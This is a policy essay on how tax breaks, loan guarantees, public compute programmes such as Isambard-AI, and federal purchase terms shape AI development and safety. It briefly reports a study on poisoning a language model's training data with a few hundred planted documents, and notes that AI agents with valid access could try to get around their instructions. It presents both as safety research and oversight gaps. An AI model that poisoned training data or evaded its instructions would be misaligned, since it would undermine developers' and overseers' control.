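A July 2025 executive order, mainly about sites and permits, tells the Commerce Department to support data centre projects more directly, through grants, loans, loan guarantees and tax incentives. It also allows offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits to purchases for a set period. When Chen wrote, the White House had not announced how it would provide this aid. Stargate, the $500 billion data centre venture that President Trump announced with OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX in January 2025, involved no public funds.

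In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress on extending the CHIPS Act's tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. A credit for factories increases the supply of chips, which can go to data centres anywhere, while a credit for data centres increases the demand for chips. If factories are already working at full capacity, part of the money spent on a data centre credit goes into higher chip prices.

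In August 2025 the government also used CHIPS Act money to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel promised to keep supplying chips to the Defense Department, but that promise does not govern how anyone uses AI. Because Intel is not a frontier developer, the stake gives the government only an indirect interest in faster AI development. A stake in a frontier developer would give it a direct reason not to press the company hard.

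### Moving a data centre or adding one

In 2009 Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia for a new data centre. When the company appeared to favour Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built in North Carolina. The tax break probably did not increase the world's supply of compute, because Apple was going to build in one state or the other.

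State evaluations do not separate data centres that would not have been built at all without an exemption from those that would have been built in another state. They estimate a "but for" percentage, the share of a state's data centres that would not be there without the exemption. A centre that would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring state counts in full. The percentage therefore measures the exemption's effect on the state and is a poor measure of its effect on the number of data centres worldwide.

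The estimates differ widely even for a single state. *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), by Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), attributes up to 90% of the activity at subsidised data centres to the exemption. JLARC first calculated that the exemption was worth 21% of the centres' estimated operating costs over 20 years. It then used a scale by the economist Timothy Bartik that converts the size of an incentive into the share of business decisions it is likely to change.

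JLARC acknowledges that this method considers only cost, not other reasons for choosing a site, and that nobody can verify executives' motives. Virginia has many attractions besides the exemption, including cheap power, dense fibre networks and the federal government as a nearby customer. Data centre representatives told the commission that the exemption decided the choice between sites that otherwise cost about the same, but they had an interest in keeping it.

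Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, borrowed the 90% figure. For the second, Justice and Shepherd had tax records on 34 data centres that used or had applied for the exemption, plus a commercial database of centres in all 50 states. Using a statistical model that allows for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, they attributed only 30% of Georgia's data centre construction to the exemption. On that estimate, for every dollar of tax relief that changed a decision, the state gave up another $2.33 to companies that would have built there anyway.

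The 30% figure is more credible because it draws on what companies actually built. It also fits Justice and Shepherd's account of site selection, in which companies first rule out disaster-prone places, then compare infrastructure and electricity, and usually consider tax breaks only once they have a shortlist. In other industries, companies would have made the same choice without the incentive 75% to 98% of the time, according to a 2018 Upjohn Institute study cited in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

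The effect on the world's compute is likely to be much smaller than 30%. Suppose the exemption accounts for 30 of every 100 data centres in Georgia, but companies would have built 27 of those 30 in other states without it. The exemption would then have added only three data centres to the world's total for every 100 in Georgia. The 27 is invented for this example, and neither state's evaluation estimates the real number.

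Companies may have more choice about where to train AI models than about where to do other computing work. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) notes that areas far from customers could still compete for some AI workloads, such as training. State tax breaks may therefore influence where companies train models more than where they serve users.

### How much compute a tax exemption adds

When nearly every state offers an exemption, moving to another state does not change the price much, so it is more useful to estimate how much all the exemptions together add. The following illustration uses assumed values.

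Suppose equipment makes up 60% of a project's cost and the exemption saves 6% on it. The whole project becomes cheaper by:

0.60 × 6% = 3.6%

Suppose also that the demand for compute has a price elasticity of 1.5, meaning that companies buy 1.5% more when the cost falls by 1%. The amount of compute then rises by:

1.5 × 3.6% = 5.4%

If total compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, it takes ln(1.054) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.057 years to grow by 5.4%, so the exemption brings compute forward by about three weeks.

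Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that repeal could raise costs by 7% or more. The same calculation with a 7% increase shifts AI development by about six weeks, as does doubling the assumed elasticity to 3 instead. For a shift of half a year, the exemptions would have to be several times larger, or demand far more sensitive to price.

Three weeks is probably too high for the state exemptions, because the calculation applies the saving to every data centre in the world and assumes that companies can buy the additional chips and electricity without driving up prices. A few more weeks' worth of compute would make AI slightly more or less safe, depending on the strength of the safety tax, as in Jensen and colleagues' model.

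### When the constraint is power or finance

Lower taxes do not help a company that has the money for a data centre but cannot get electricity for it. JLARC forecast in 2024 that unconstrained demand for power in Virginia would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. Meeting even half of that demand would be difficult. Without the state's clean-energy requirements, it would take about one new large gas plant every two years for 15 years. If utilities fall behind, one of the main ways they can protect the grid is to make new large customers wait.

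Suppose a company has the chips and buildings for a large training cluster but must wait a year for a grid connection. A federal loan for a transmission line that cuts the wait to six months would bring the whole cluster into use six months earlier. The increase in computing power available worldwide would be smaller if the company would otherwise have used the chips elsewhere in the meantime. But the loan would still speed up that project far more than a tax exemption that saved a few weeks. In its October 2025 letter, OpenAI also pointed to federal programmes that could speed up transmission lines.

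Loan guarantees could also speed up construction by companies that rely on borrowing. The government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. If a guarantee cuts the rate on a five-year, $10 billion loan from 9% to 6%, the company saves $300 million a year, or $1.5 billion in total. That is 15% of the amount borrowed, about four times the 3.6% saving from the tax exemption. With the same elasticity and growth rate, a 15% saving for all builders would bring compute forward by two to three months.

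Chen argues that AI data centres do not lack private capital and that the federal government is mainly making returns more certain. This argument applies better to the largest companies than to smaller builders, who borrow against chips that quickly lose value. It has also weakened now that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow. If lenders become more cautious, some projects could need a government guarantee to go ahead.

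### The expectation of a rescue

A government can also affect investment without lending anything, when companies and their lenders expect it to rescue them if their investments fail. This creates what economists call moral hazard, because the companies and lenders keep the profits if demand for AI grows as they hope but share the losses with taxpayers if it does not.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and is equally likely to bring in $150 million or $30 million. It brings in $90 million on average, so the company should not build it. But if the company expects the government to cover half of any loss, it stands to gain $50 million or lose $35 million, an average profit of $7.5 million. The company then builds, taxpayers lose $17.5 million on average, and the combined average loss is still $10 million.

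The expectation of a rescue does more damage in a race because it also puts pressure on cautious companies. A developer that waits for proof of demand may fall behind a rival that has borrowed heavily. Companies also have a reason to make themselves indispensable, since a government is more likely to rescue a firm whose models run its hospitals and armed forces. This deepens the government's dependence on a few suppliers.

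A rescue is conceivable because so much money is at stake. Chen cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that $5 trillion of planned investment in AI infrastructure worldwide would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% return. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy organisation critical of large technology companies, says the US government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". She points to the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration treats frontier AI as an existential contest with China. The Intel purchase and the executive order's list of loans and guarantees also suggest that the government is willing to use public money.

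In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the company's investments and then withdrew the remark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that other frontier companies would replace any that failed.

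These denials are some evidence against a future rescue, but they do not rule one out. Sacks's argument works if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but it is weaker if demand falls short across the industry and several companies and their lenders are in trouble at once. A government that has sincerely ruled out a rescue may then change its mind, and investors know this.

The evidence for an implicit government guarantee is thin, consisting mostly of political statements and aid to particular firms. A better test would be whether lenders charge AI companies lower interest rates than their finances justify, and whether those rates fall when officials hint at support. Without such evidence, a large loan to an AI company may only mean that the lender expects the company to succeed.

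The effect on safety also depends on which losses investors expect the government to cover. Protection against weak demand encourages companies to build more and faster. Covering the cost of an AI accident would be worse, because companies would have less financial reason to prevent one. A government that wants to support construction could offer a contract that covers losses from weak demand up to a fixed limit and explicitly excludes harm caused by the company's models.

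### The case for building at home

Supporters of domestic subsidies can argue that someone will build the data centres anyway, and that it is safer to have them in a country with strong laws and security. American courts can order a company in Texas to hand over records or stop operating a system. A government abroad might seize the machines, pressure the staff or let its intelligence services copy the model weights. Public money that keeps a frontier training cluster in the United States may reduce risk even if it adds somewhat to the total supply of compute.

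This is a serious argument because, as Chen notes, many other countries have land available and can supply energy sooner than the ageing US grid can. OpenAI and its partners are already planning a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. For such projects, moving a data centre abroad could affect AI risk more than building an additional one.

But the argument does little to support the state exemptions, which mostly influence which American state a company builds in. A data centre in Georgia is under the same federal law as one in Virginia. The case for federal aid is better, provided that the aid changes which country a company builds in and that the law there is stronger. A tax break does not itself protect a company from theft, and the state exemptions do not require companies to improve their security.

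Another executive order of July 2025 promotes the export of American AI systems, with loans, guarantees and equity investments from federal agencies. According to Dean Ball, the main author of the AI Action Plan, the order's main purpose is to help build AI data centres in other countries. This may give the United States influence over places that would otherwise buy Chinese systems, but it also puts American models on machines abroad. A company could train a model in Texas with public help and then keep copies of the weights overseas to serve customers there, unless the terms of the aid forbade it.

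## Public computing for researchers and small firms

Public compute programmes mainly serve universities, public bodies and small firms, while tax breaks for data centres mostly help companies that would have bought the equipment anyway. Some users of the public programmes study how AI systems fail, and others are trying to build more powerful ones, so the effect on AI risk depends largely on who gets the computing time.

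### From public money to machine time

Isambard-AI in Bristol is the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR). In October 2023 the Treasury funded UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, which gave the University of Bristol a grant to buy the machine and run it until the end of 2029. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it from 5,448 Nvidia chips. In its project description, *Schedule 4*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing expected the whole machine to be working by September 2024, but Williams (2025) reported in *The Isambards* in June 2025 that the larger part was only about to come online.

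UKRI allocates computing time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for an hour. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if it ran continuously. Newcomers can request 10,000 through the Gateway route. In *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI promises them a light-touch review by one member of staff and access within about a month.

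Larger projects face more competition. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered 8 million GPU hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals, from a pool in which the scores they gave could not affect their own ranking. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and allocate hours to the top tier first, drawing lots among strong proposals if there are not enough hours for all of them.

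Academics pay nothing, but companies must cover part of a project's cost. When a small company is developing a product, the free compute can make up at most 45% of the eligible costs, so a company that receives compute worth £450,000 must run a project with at least £1 million in eligible costs and find the other £550,000 itself. The limit comes from subsidy law rather than concern about safety, but it discourages companies from applying for time they have no serious use for.

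Once a project starts, the operator limits how quickly it can use its hours, and officials can pause it to make room for urgent national work. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use* policy forbids anything outside the approved project, and its *Access Terms* bind the user's institution. UKRI can also inspect financial records and ask for reports for up to seven years after the grant ends. But the grant terms in the centre's *Schedule 1* define the funded project as buying and running the machine, and expressly exclude users' research. These rights help UKRI check whether Bristol spent the money properly, but they were not designed to show what users trained.

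### Five approaches

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) compares programmes in six jurisdictions and finds that governments have not settled on one approach. The table uses the paper's 2024 information for the EU, India and China, and newer figures for the United States and Britain.

| Programme | Capacity or public money | Main users | Price to user | Conditions |
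|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Machines and services from federal agencies and over 25 private partners | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions | Free | Selection on research merit |
| UK AI Research Resource | 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025; 420 planned by 2030 | Academics, public bodies and mainly smaller firms | Free for academics; firms share project costs | Work in the UK that aims to benefit the UK |
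| EU supercomputers | Half the time reserved for EU-based researchers; member states control the rest | Academics, public bodies and firms in strategic sectors | Free for research | Publication of research results |
| India's subsidised processors | $600 million | Firms, start-ups and universities | Subsidised | No resale; government oversight |
| China's city vouchers | Varies by city | AI start-ups and researchers | 40–50% discount | Local presence; registration of large language models |

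One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. "AI exaFLOPS" refers to the less precise calculations that AI systems use. These ratings are theoretical maximums, and training runs achieve much less.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). The National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the pilot has supported over 800 projects. The foundation is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's new operations centre (Bruch, 2026). But GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says this money cannot pay for new machines, so NAIRR's capacity depends on what agencies and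 companies contribute.

At the EU's planned AI gigafactories, governments would buy computing time on machines that companies own. No government has yet had to decide how to share out that time, so it would be fairly easy to reserve some of it for safety research in the original contracts.

India and China mainly make private computing cheaper. India's ban on resale protects public money and also helps safety, because a company could otherwise resell its subsidised time to someone the government had never checked. China's vouchers let users choose their supplier, but a supplier with market power could respond by raising its prices, as in Xu and colleagues' model.

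The Ada Lovelace Institute lists safety requirements among the conditions that governments attach to public compute, but the most common conditions require users to publish their results openly or adopt particular licences.

### How much time goes to safety research

None of the five programmes appears to publish what share of its machine time goes to research on safety, security or evaluation. The US announcement gives the number of projects but not how many concern safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison has no figures on what users do with their machine time. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees dedicated access for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, without specifying how much. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute, but that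 is the value of the whole programme, not of the time AISI uses.

The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes two AISI projects. In one, AISI worked with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to test how easily an attacker could corrupt a language model by planting documents in its training data. A few hundred documents were enough, far fewer than the researchers had expected. The other project examined how descriptions of AI in a model's training data affect its later behaviour.

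The UK government also supports outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which offers up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud. The computing access it offers AI start-ups was worth about £20 million a year at launch, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*, and the government has since doubled it. Start-ups therefore appear to have more public compute to apply for than independent safety researchers do, although the two sums are not strictly comparable and leave out AISI's own access.

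The government's 2023 grant for Isambard-AI listed AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and barred commercial use. The six priority areas in the 2026 open access call included medical research and fusion energy but not safety. A safety project could still apply under AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms. Companies can now use the machine to develop products that are not yet on the market, perhaps because the grant counts experimental development as research.

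### The case that public compute lowers risk

Safety research is partly what economists call a public good, because other developers can use a published result without paying for it. Suppose a new test for deceptive behaviour costs £1 million to develop and would save each of ten developers £300,000. The test is worth £3 million to the ten together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Counting the benefit to the public widens the gap between what the research is worth and what a company will spend on it. Free machine time can help fill that gap, particularly for university groups, which have no product of their own to use it on instead.

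The data-poisoning project is a good example. The University of Bristol presents its result as valuable because it is a warning to every developer that collects training text from the internet. Such experiments also need a lot of compute, because researchers have to train models on corrupted data rather than just query a finished one.

Outside researchers also need machines to check what companies say about their models. In *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to the UK government, Heim and Anderljung (2022) worry that such scrutiny will decline as the gap between companies and universities widens. They point to BLOOM, an openly available language model that needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run. A suitable machine cost over $199,000 when it was released, far beyond most research budgets.

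Public compute alone does not let researchers study the most capable models in detail, because these are usually available only through the companies that own them. A university can run and examine an open model on a public machine, but it needs the owner's permission to examine a closed model's weights. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) can test some models before release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that publicly accountable tests are needed because companies' own safety research varies in quality, and that some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments have. Independent researchers can check AISI's published methods, but they cannot easily repeat its tests on closed models.

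Public machines may also reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, says public compute became essential once companies abroad started cutting off access to major commercial models without warning. Britain can train and run its own models on Isambard-AI, and the centre plans to run them as a service for a wide range of users.

### How public compute could raise risk

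Public compute can also bring new developers into the race. In the UK, government-backed start-ups can receive up to 1 million GPU hours each, which the government says will help them train state-of-the-art models. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs the scheme, reports in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU hours in three months. That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Some of the applicants are building frontier models, and each new competitor brings its own risk.

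The published selection rules do little to address what a dangerous user might do. Gateway staff assess whether a project is novel, useful and in line with government policy. Applicants also submit compliance information and must meet UKRI's principles for checking research partners, which are meant to protect international collaborations. In the UKRI route for small firms, staff also check whether the compliance information raises concerns. These checks may catch a front company for a hostile state but are less suited to catching a legitimate laboratory that trains a risky model by accident or without thinking about misuse.

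The larger open access projects must explain how they will manage ethical issues, and reviewers score the answer. However, the reviewers are other applicants, and a materials scientist may know very little about biological weapons. Heim and Anderljung cite a team that reversed the aim of its drug-discovery system and found new toxins, some of which the system predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A reviewer who looked only at the original medical goal might have seen no problem.

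Requiring researchers to publish results can make this problem worse. The usual reason for the requirement is that taxpayers should benefit from research they pay for, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests it as a remedy for "value capture", in which private companies gain most from public investment. The requirement is sensible for most research, but if a project produces a model that could help someone design toxins, publishing its weights would put it beyond anyone's control. The terms should let researchers publish the scientific findings and keep the weights private.

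National rivalry may also affect how governments use these machines. The UK roadmap cites multibillion-dollar commitments by the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as a reason to act quickly. China is building its own supply partly in response to American export controls. A rival may find it hard to tell a civilian research cluster from a military one, particularly when the Gateway route is meant to attract defence projects. The British programme is too small to start a race by itself, but each country's spending gives the others another argument for spending more.

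Some of the public money also goes to the dominant suppliers. Isambard-AI's chips are worth around £25,000 each, or about £136 million in total. The UK is buying capacity from commercial cloud companies, and its *Cloud access call* offered small firms up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project. These amounts are tiny compared with what the big technology companies invest, so they probably do little to strengthen the suppliers.

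Researchers' dependence on those suppliers is a bigger concern. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a researcher who wants to test a company's claims may have to use resources that the company helps provide. Britain has more control because it pays for its own machines, and it has promised to use a range of suppliers. In October 2026 UKRI replaced Cambridge's Dawn machine, which used Intel chips, with Zenith, which Cambridge built in partnership with AMD. This reduces dependence on Nvidia, but Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American.

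### What one award can train

People usually reply to these concerns that public machines are too small to produce frontier models. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had about 37 times as many AI chips as Isambard-AI. If each Isambard-AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about a tenth of its headline rating, one GPU hour provides about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

| Use of Isambard-AI | GPU hours | Training operations |
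|---|---|---|
| Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Largest start-up award | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Largest open access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| The whole machine for a year | 48 million | 6.9 × 10^25 |

The largest award provides only a fifth of the 10^25 operations at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Reaching that level would take the whole machine about 53 days, during which no other project could use it. Public programmes are therefore unlikely to produce today's most capable general models.

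The reply is less convincing for models that are a few years behind the frontier. Training GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, took around 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would now take about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. A start-up award would provide more than five times that much, though the company would also need the right data and skills. This probably adds little risk at present, because companies already publish the weights of models at least as capable as GPT-4.

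Specialised models are more worrying because a dangerous biological model could need no more computing power to train than the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. Training AlphaFold 2 would take at most about 70,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, which is near the bottom of the open access range.

Small machines are less of a handicap for safety research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters of chips and better software and support. A modest programme can therefore pay for many useful safety experiments without enabling anyone to train a frontier model. Such a programme is likely to reduce risk overall if safety researchers get a real share of the computing time and officials screen the few projects that could do serious harm.

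### Rules for dividing up the time

The simplest improvement would be to publish how many GPU hours go to each subject. Applicants already describe their projects on UKRI's online portal, so officials would only have to add a category for safety, security and evaluation research. This would let them see whether safety researchers are being turned down or not applying. Officials should give safety research a larger share of the hours if applicants are being turned down, or offer grants to pay staff if researchers aren't applying.

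A government could reserve a share for safety work. Ten per cent of Isambard-AI would be 4.8 million GPU hours a year, enough for more than three of the largest open access awards. Some of that time should go to researchers outside government, since AISI controls its own allocation and may not want to support work that criticises its methods. If there were too few good proposals, officials could release the unused hours to other projects after a few months. They would also have to exempt the reserved time from their right to pause users, or safety researchers could lose it to higher-priority projects.

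Heim and Anderljung propose tiered screening, with closer review of how responsibly a project will develop its model if it uses more compute. Britain already reviews large projects more closely, but mainly for scientific quality and feasibility. In an earlier UKRI scheme, users without a previous award received their full compute hours only after showing in the first month that their plans worked. Officials could also check safety at that point, when they would have early results to review as well as the applicants' promises.

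Some smaller projects should also get closer review, because a biological model can be dangerous at a scale that would be modest for a chatbot. Engineering biology is one of the British programme's priority areas, so officials could ask every applicant in that field what the finished model might help someone make and who could use it. A specialist would need to read only the answers that raised concerns, which would keep costs down. Heim and Anderljung also suggest that a public compute programme host risky models itself and let outsiders use them but not copy the weights. The service planned in Bristol could eventually do this, if its security were strong enough.

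Limits on very large training runs are less urgent, because the current maximum awards already keep each project well below 10^25 operations. But the maximum applies to each award separately, and organisations can apply as many times as they like. A company could also train most of a model on commercial machines and finish it on a public one. A limit meant to control risk would have to count all the compute used to train a model, including any the company bought elsewhere.

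The planned expansion will make such a limit more important. A single run using 20 times Isambard-AI's capacity could pass 10^25 operations in under three days and 10^26 in about four weeks. But the new capacity will be spread over several machines and cloud services, so no single project could use it all. The government expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by 2030, so public machines will probably fall further behind the largest private ones even as they become much more powerful. It would be easier to agree on a limit now, before any user has a project that would exceed it.

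## How government purchase terms become rules for AI developers

Free computing time mostly goes to researchers and small firms, so the conditions attached to it have little effect on the companies that build frontier models. Purchase contracts can influence those companies because they want governments as customers. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, puts US federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year. Only $3.3 billion was spent on AI in 2022, but Microsoft and Google also sell the government other technology, so a dispute with it could lose them much more than an AI contract.

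### Cloud security and defence contractors

A company normally needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to sell a cloud service to a US federal agency. The program gives agencies a common security assessment, so each buyer does not have to repeat the work. Jessica Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) describes how FedRAMP began as guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government. Congress later put it into law.

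FedRAMP builds on security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Agencies and cloud providers use these standards to rate each system low, moderate or high, based on how harmful it would be if someone read, altered or blocked access to its data. Higher-rated systems need stricter controls in areas such as user access, activity logs and the response to a break-in.

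The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defense contractors' computer systems. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified government information. At first, contractors only had to declare that they were secure. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic.

The Pentagon responded with three levels of checking: a company's own assessment, a review of its security plans with an interview, and an on-site inspection. It also proposed the first version of CMMC, which would have required on-site checks of most suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, and a revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker reports official estimates of about $14,300 a year for a company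 that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that needs outside certification, excluding the cost of the security measures. CMMC is now a contract clause, and a company must hold the level the Pentagon specifies for the work.

The 2019 audit is a reason not to rely on AI developers' own declarations of safety. Outside checks could be cheaper for frontier models than they were for defence suppliers, because only a few companies build these models and one inspection of a developer could serve every contractor that uses its model.

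### Risks the security checks miss

FedRAMP and CMMC protect information systems and the government data in them, but they do not measure what an AI model can do. An agency could run a chatbot on a fully approved cloud service even if the model would give a novice useful advice on making a toxin.

The checks offer some protection against model theft. If a developer keeps its model weights on an approved service, the access controls that protect the agency's data also make the weights harder to copy. But the developer probably has other copies on its training cluster and on the machines that serve commercial customers, and the assessment of the government service does not cover those systems. CMMC helps even less, because it applies to contractors that handle certain government information, which would not normally include a model that a company trained for its own purposes.

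The checks also largely do not cover loss of control. Good activity logs and narrow permissions can limit the damage when an AI agent misbehaves, but an agent with a valid login passes the access checks whatever it does next, and a security assessor does not test whether it will try to get around its instructions.

A secure service can still be one that the agency cannot leave. The cost of approval may also increase dependence on the largest cloud companies, because a small AI developer can avoid much of that cost by selling its model through a cloud service that is already approved. Agencies then have more models to choose from, but the same few companies still run them.

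Two OMB memos from April 2025, one on using AI and the other on buying it, fill part of the gap. They tell agencies to test AI before using it in ways that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier. These duties concern the agency's own use of a system, so an agency that buys a model to summarise documents has little reason under the guidance to ask whether other customers could use it to attack a power grid.

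Schoemaker criticised the previous version of the guidance for making too few distinctions between risks. That version set the same minimum practices for an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and an AI-controlled seeker on a missile. The 2025 guidance has a single "high-impact" category, so the criticism still applies.

### The tools of a purchase

Buyers have several ways to turn a safety preference into an obligation.

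| Tool | How it works | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum condition | The agency rejects any bid that fails it | An outside laboratory must have tested the model |
| Scoring advantage | The agency gives a bid extra points | Tested models receive 10 points out of 100 |
| Contract clause | The supplier takes on a duty by signing | The supplier must report serious incidents within three days |
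| Flow-down clause | The supplier must pass the duty on to its own suppliers | A cloud company must get the same promise from the model's developer |
| Liability for false certification | The government can sue a supplier that misstates its compliance | A supplier pays damages for claiming tests that never took place |

Tillipman argues that a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first than a minimum condition, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. Suppose two bids would each score 80 points, but one receives another 10 because its model has been tested. The other company will probably have its model tested before it bids again. Once every serious bidder has done so, the agency can make testing a minimum condition without excluding anyone it wants to buy from.

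Purchase terms avoid one problem with earmarked compute. A government that subsidises safety work has to know how much of it the company would have done anyway, whereas a buyer only has to check the product or the company's conduct. But the buyer's test has to measure the right thing, because companies may do only what it rewards.

Liability makes the promises more credible. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which is useful when only insiders know whether a company ran its safety tests properly. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay. An agency can help show this by calling the requirement material in the contract, but a court will also ask whether the agency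 would have withheld payment.

### How one requirement reaches a developer

Purchase terms can bind companies that don't sell to the government directly, as a rule on political neutrality in AI shows. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and OMB followed it with a memo on "Unbiased AI Principles". The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to put an AI clause in the relevant contracts. According to Tillipman, the department treats compliance as material to both award and payment, and can end the contract of a company that does not comply. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level.

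Suppose the department hires a cloud company to run a document search tool built on another firm's AI model. The cloud company accepts the clause and must put it in its contract with the developer. The developer must then meet a federal requirement even though it has never signed a contract with the government. If the developer refuses, the cloud company has to find another model or give up the work.

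This clause has little to do with misuse or loss of control, but a government could use the same route to require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. Even without a formal flow-down clause, a contractor may demand similar promises from its AI suppliers to protect itself from liability. Tillipman expects these to include reporting incidents and cooperating with audits.

The requirement can also weaken before it reaches the developer. The department's contract is with the cloud company, which may have no right to inspect how the developer trained the model. A leading developer with many other customers can offer a short written assurance and refuse to do more. The cloud company then certifies something it cannot check, and the result may be no better than the self-declarations that failed in 2019. The clause would solve much of this problem if it gave the government the right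 to inspect the developer directly.

How much the public benefits depends on which part of the product the requirement affects. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate versions for the government, and other buyers came to expect accessibility. Similarly, if a developer has to train its model differently or guard the weights better, every customer may benefit. But a developer can easily add a filter to the government's version alone, so a rule about filters might not benefit other customers.

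### The June 2026 order

The US government was already testing frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and CAISI said it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on models that were not yet public. In March, CAISI had also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate models. GSA runs a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI.

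On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It says officials must develop classified benchmarks of AI models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends military networks, decides which models cross that threshold. NIST helps develop the benchmarks but does not designate models.

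The order also calls for a voluntary framework with three elements:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- They can work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

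The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. Just Security, a legal policy journal, argues that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create one lawfully. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold.

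OpenAI said within days that it would take part, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman gives several reasons why companies might welcome an order that cannot compel them. The terms did not exist yet, so the companies could help write them, and a working voluntary system is a good argument against a compulsory one. The companies were also already federal suppliers, and they had just seen a contract dispute lead to a government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology. A court has temporarily blocked that ban.

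### Three pathways to a binding rule

Tillipman's main argument is that the government can make the framework binding without a licence by putting the same demands into its purchase terms. She describes three pathways, starting with the most formal and visible.

First, Congress could pass a law requiring agencies to buy only from developers that take part in the framework, much as Section 508 requires them to buy accessible technology.

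The second is formal action by the executive branch. A president issues an order, OMB turns it into guidance, and officials amend the purchasing rules or write temporary ones. The neutrality clause came about this way. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security went further by directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies. This directive applies even to companies that work only as subcontractors.

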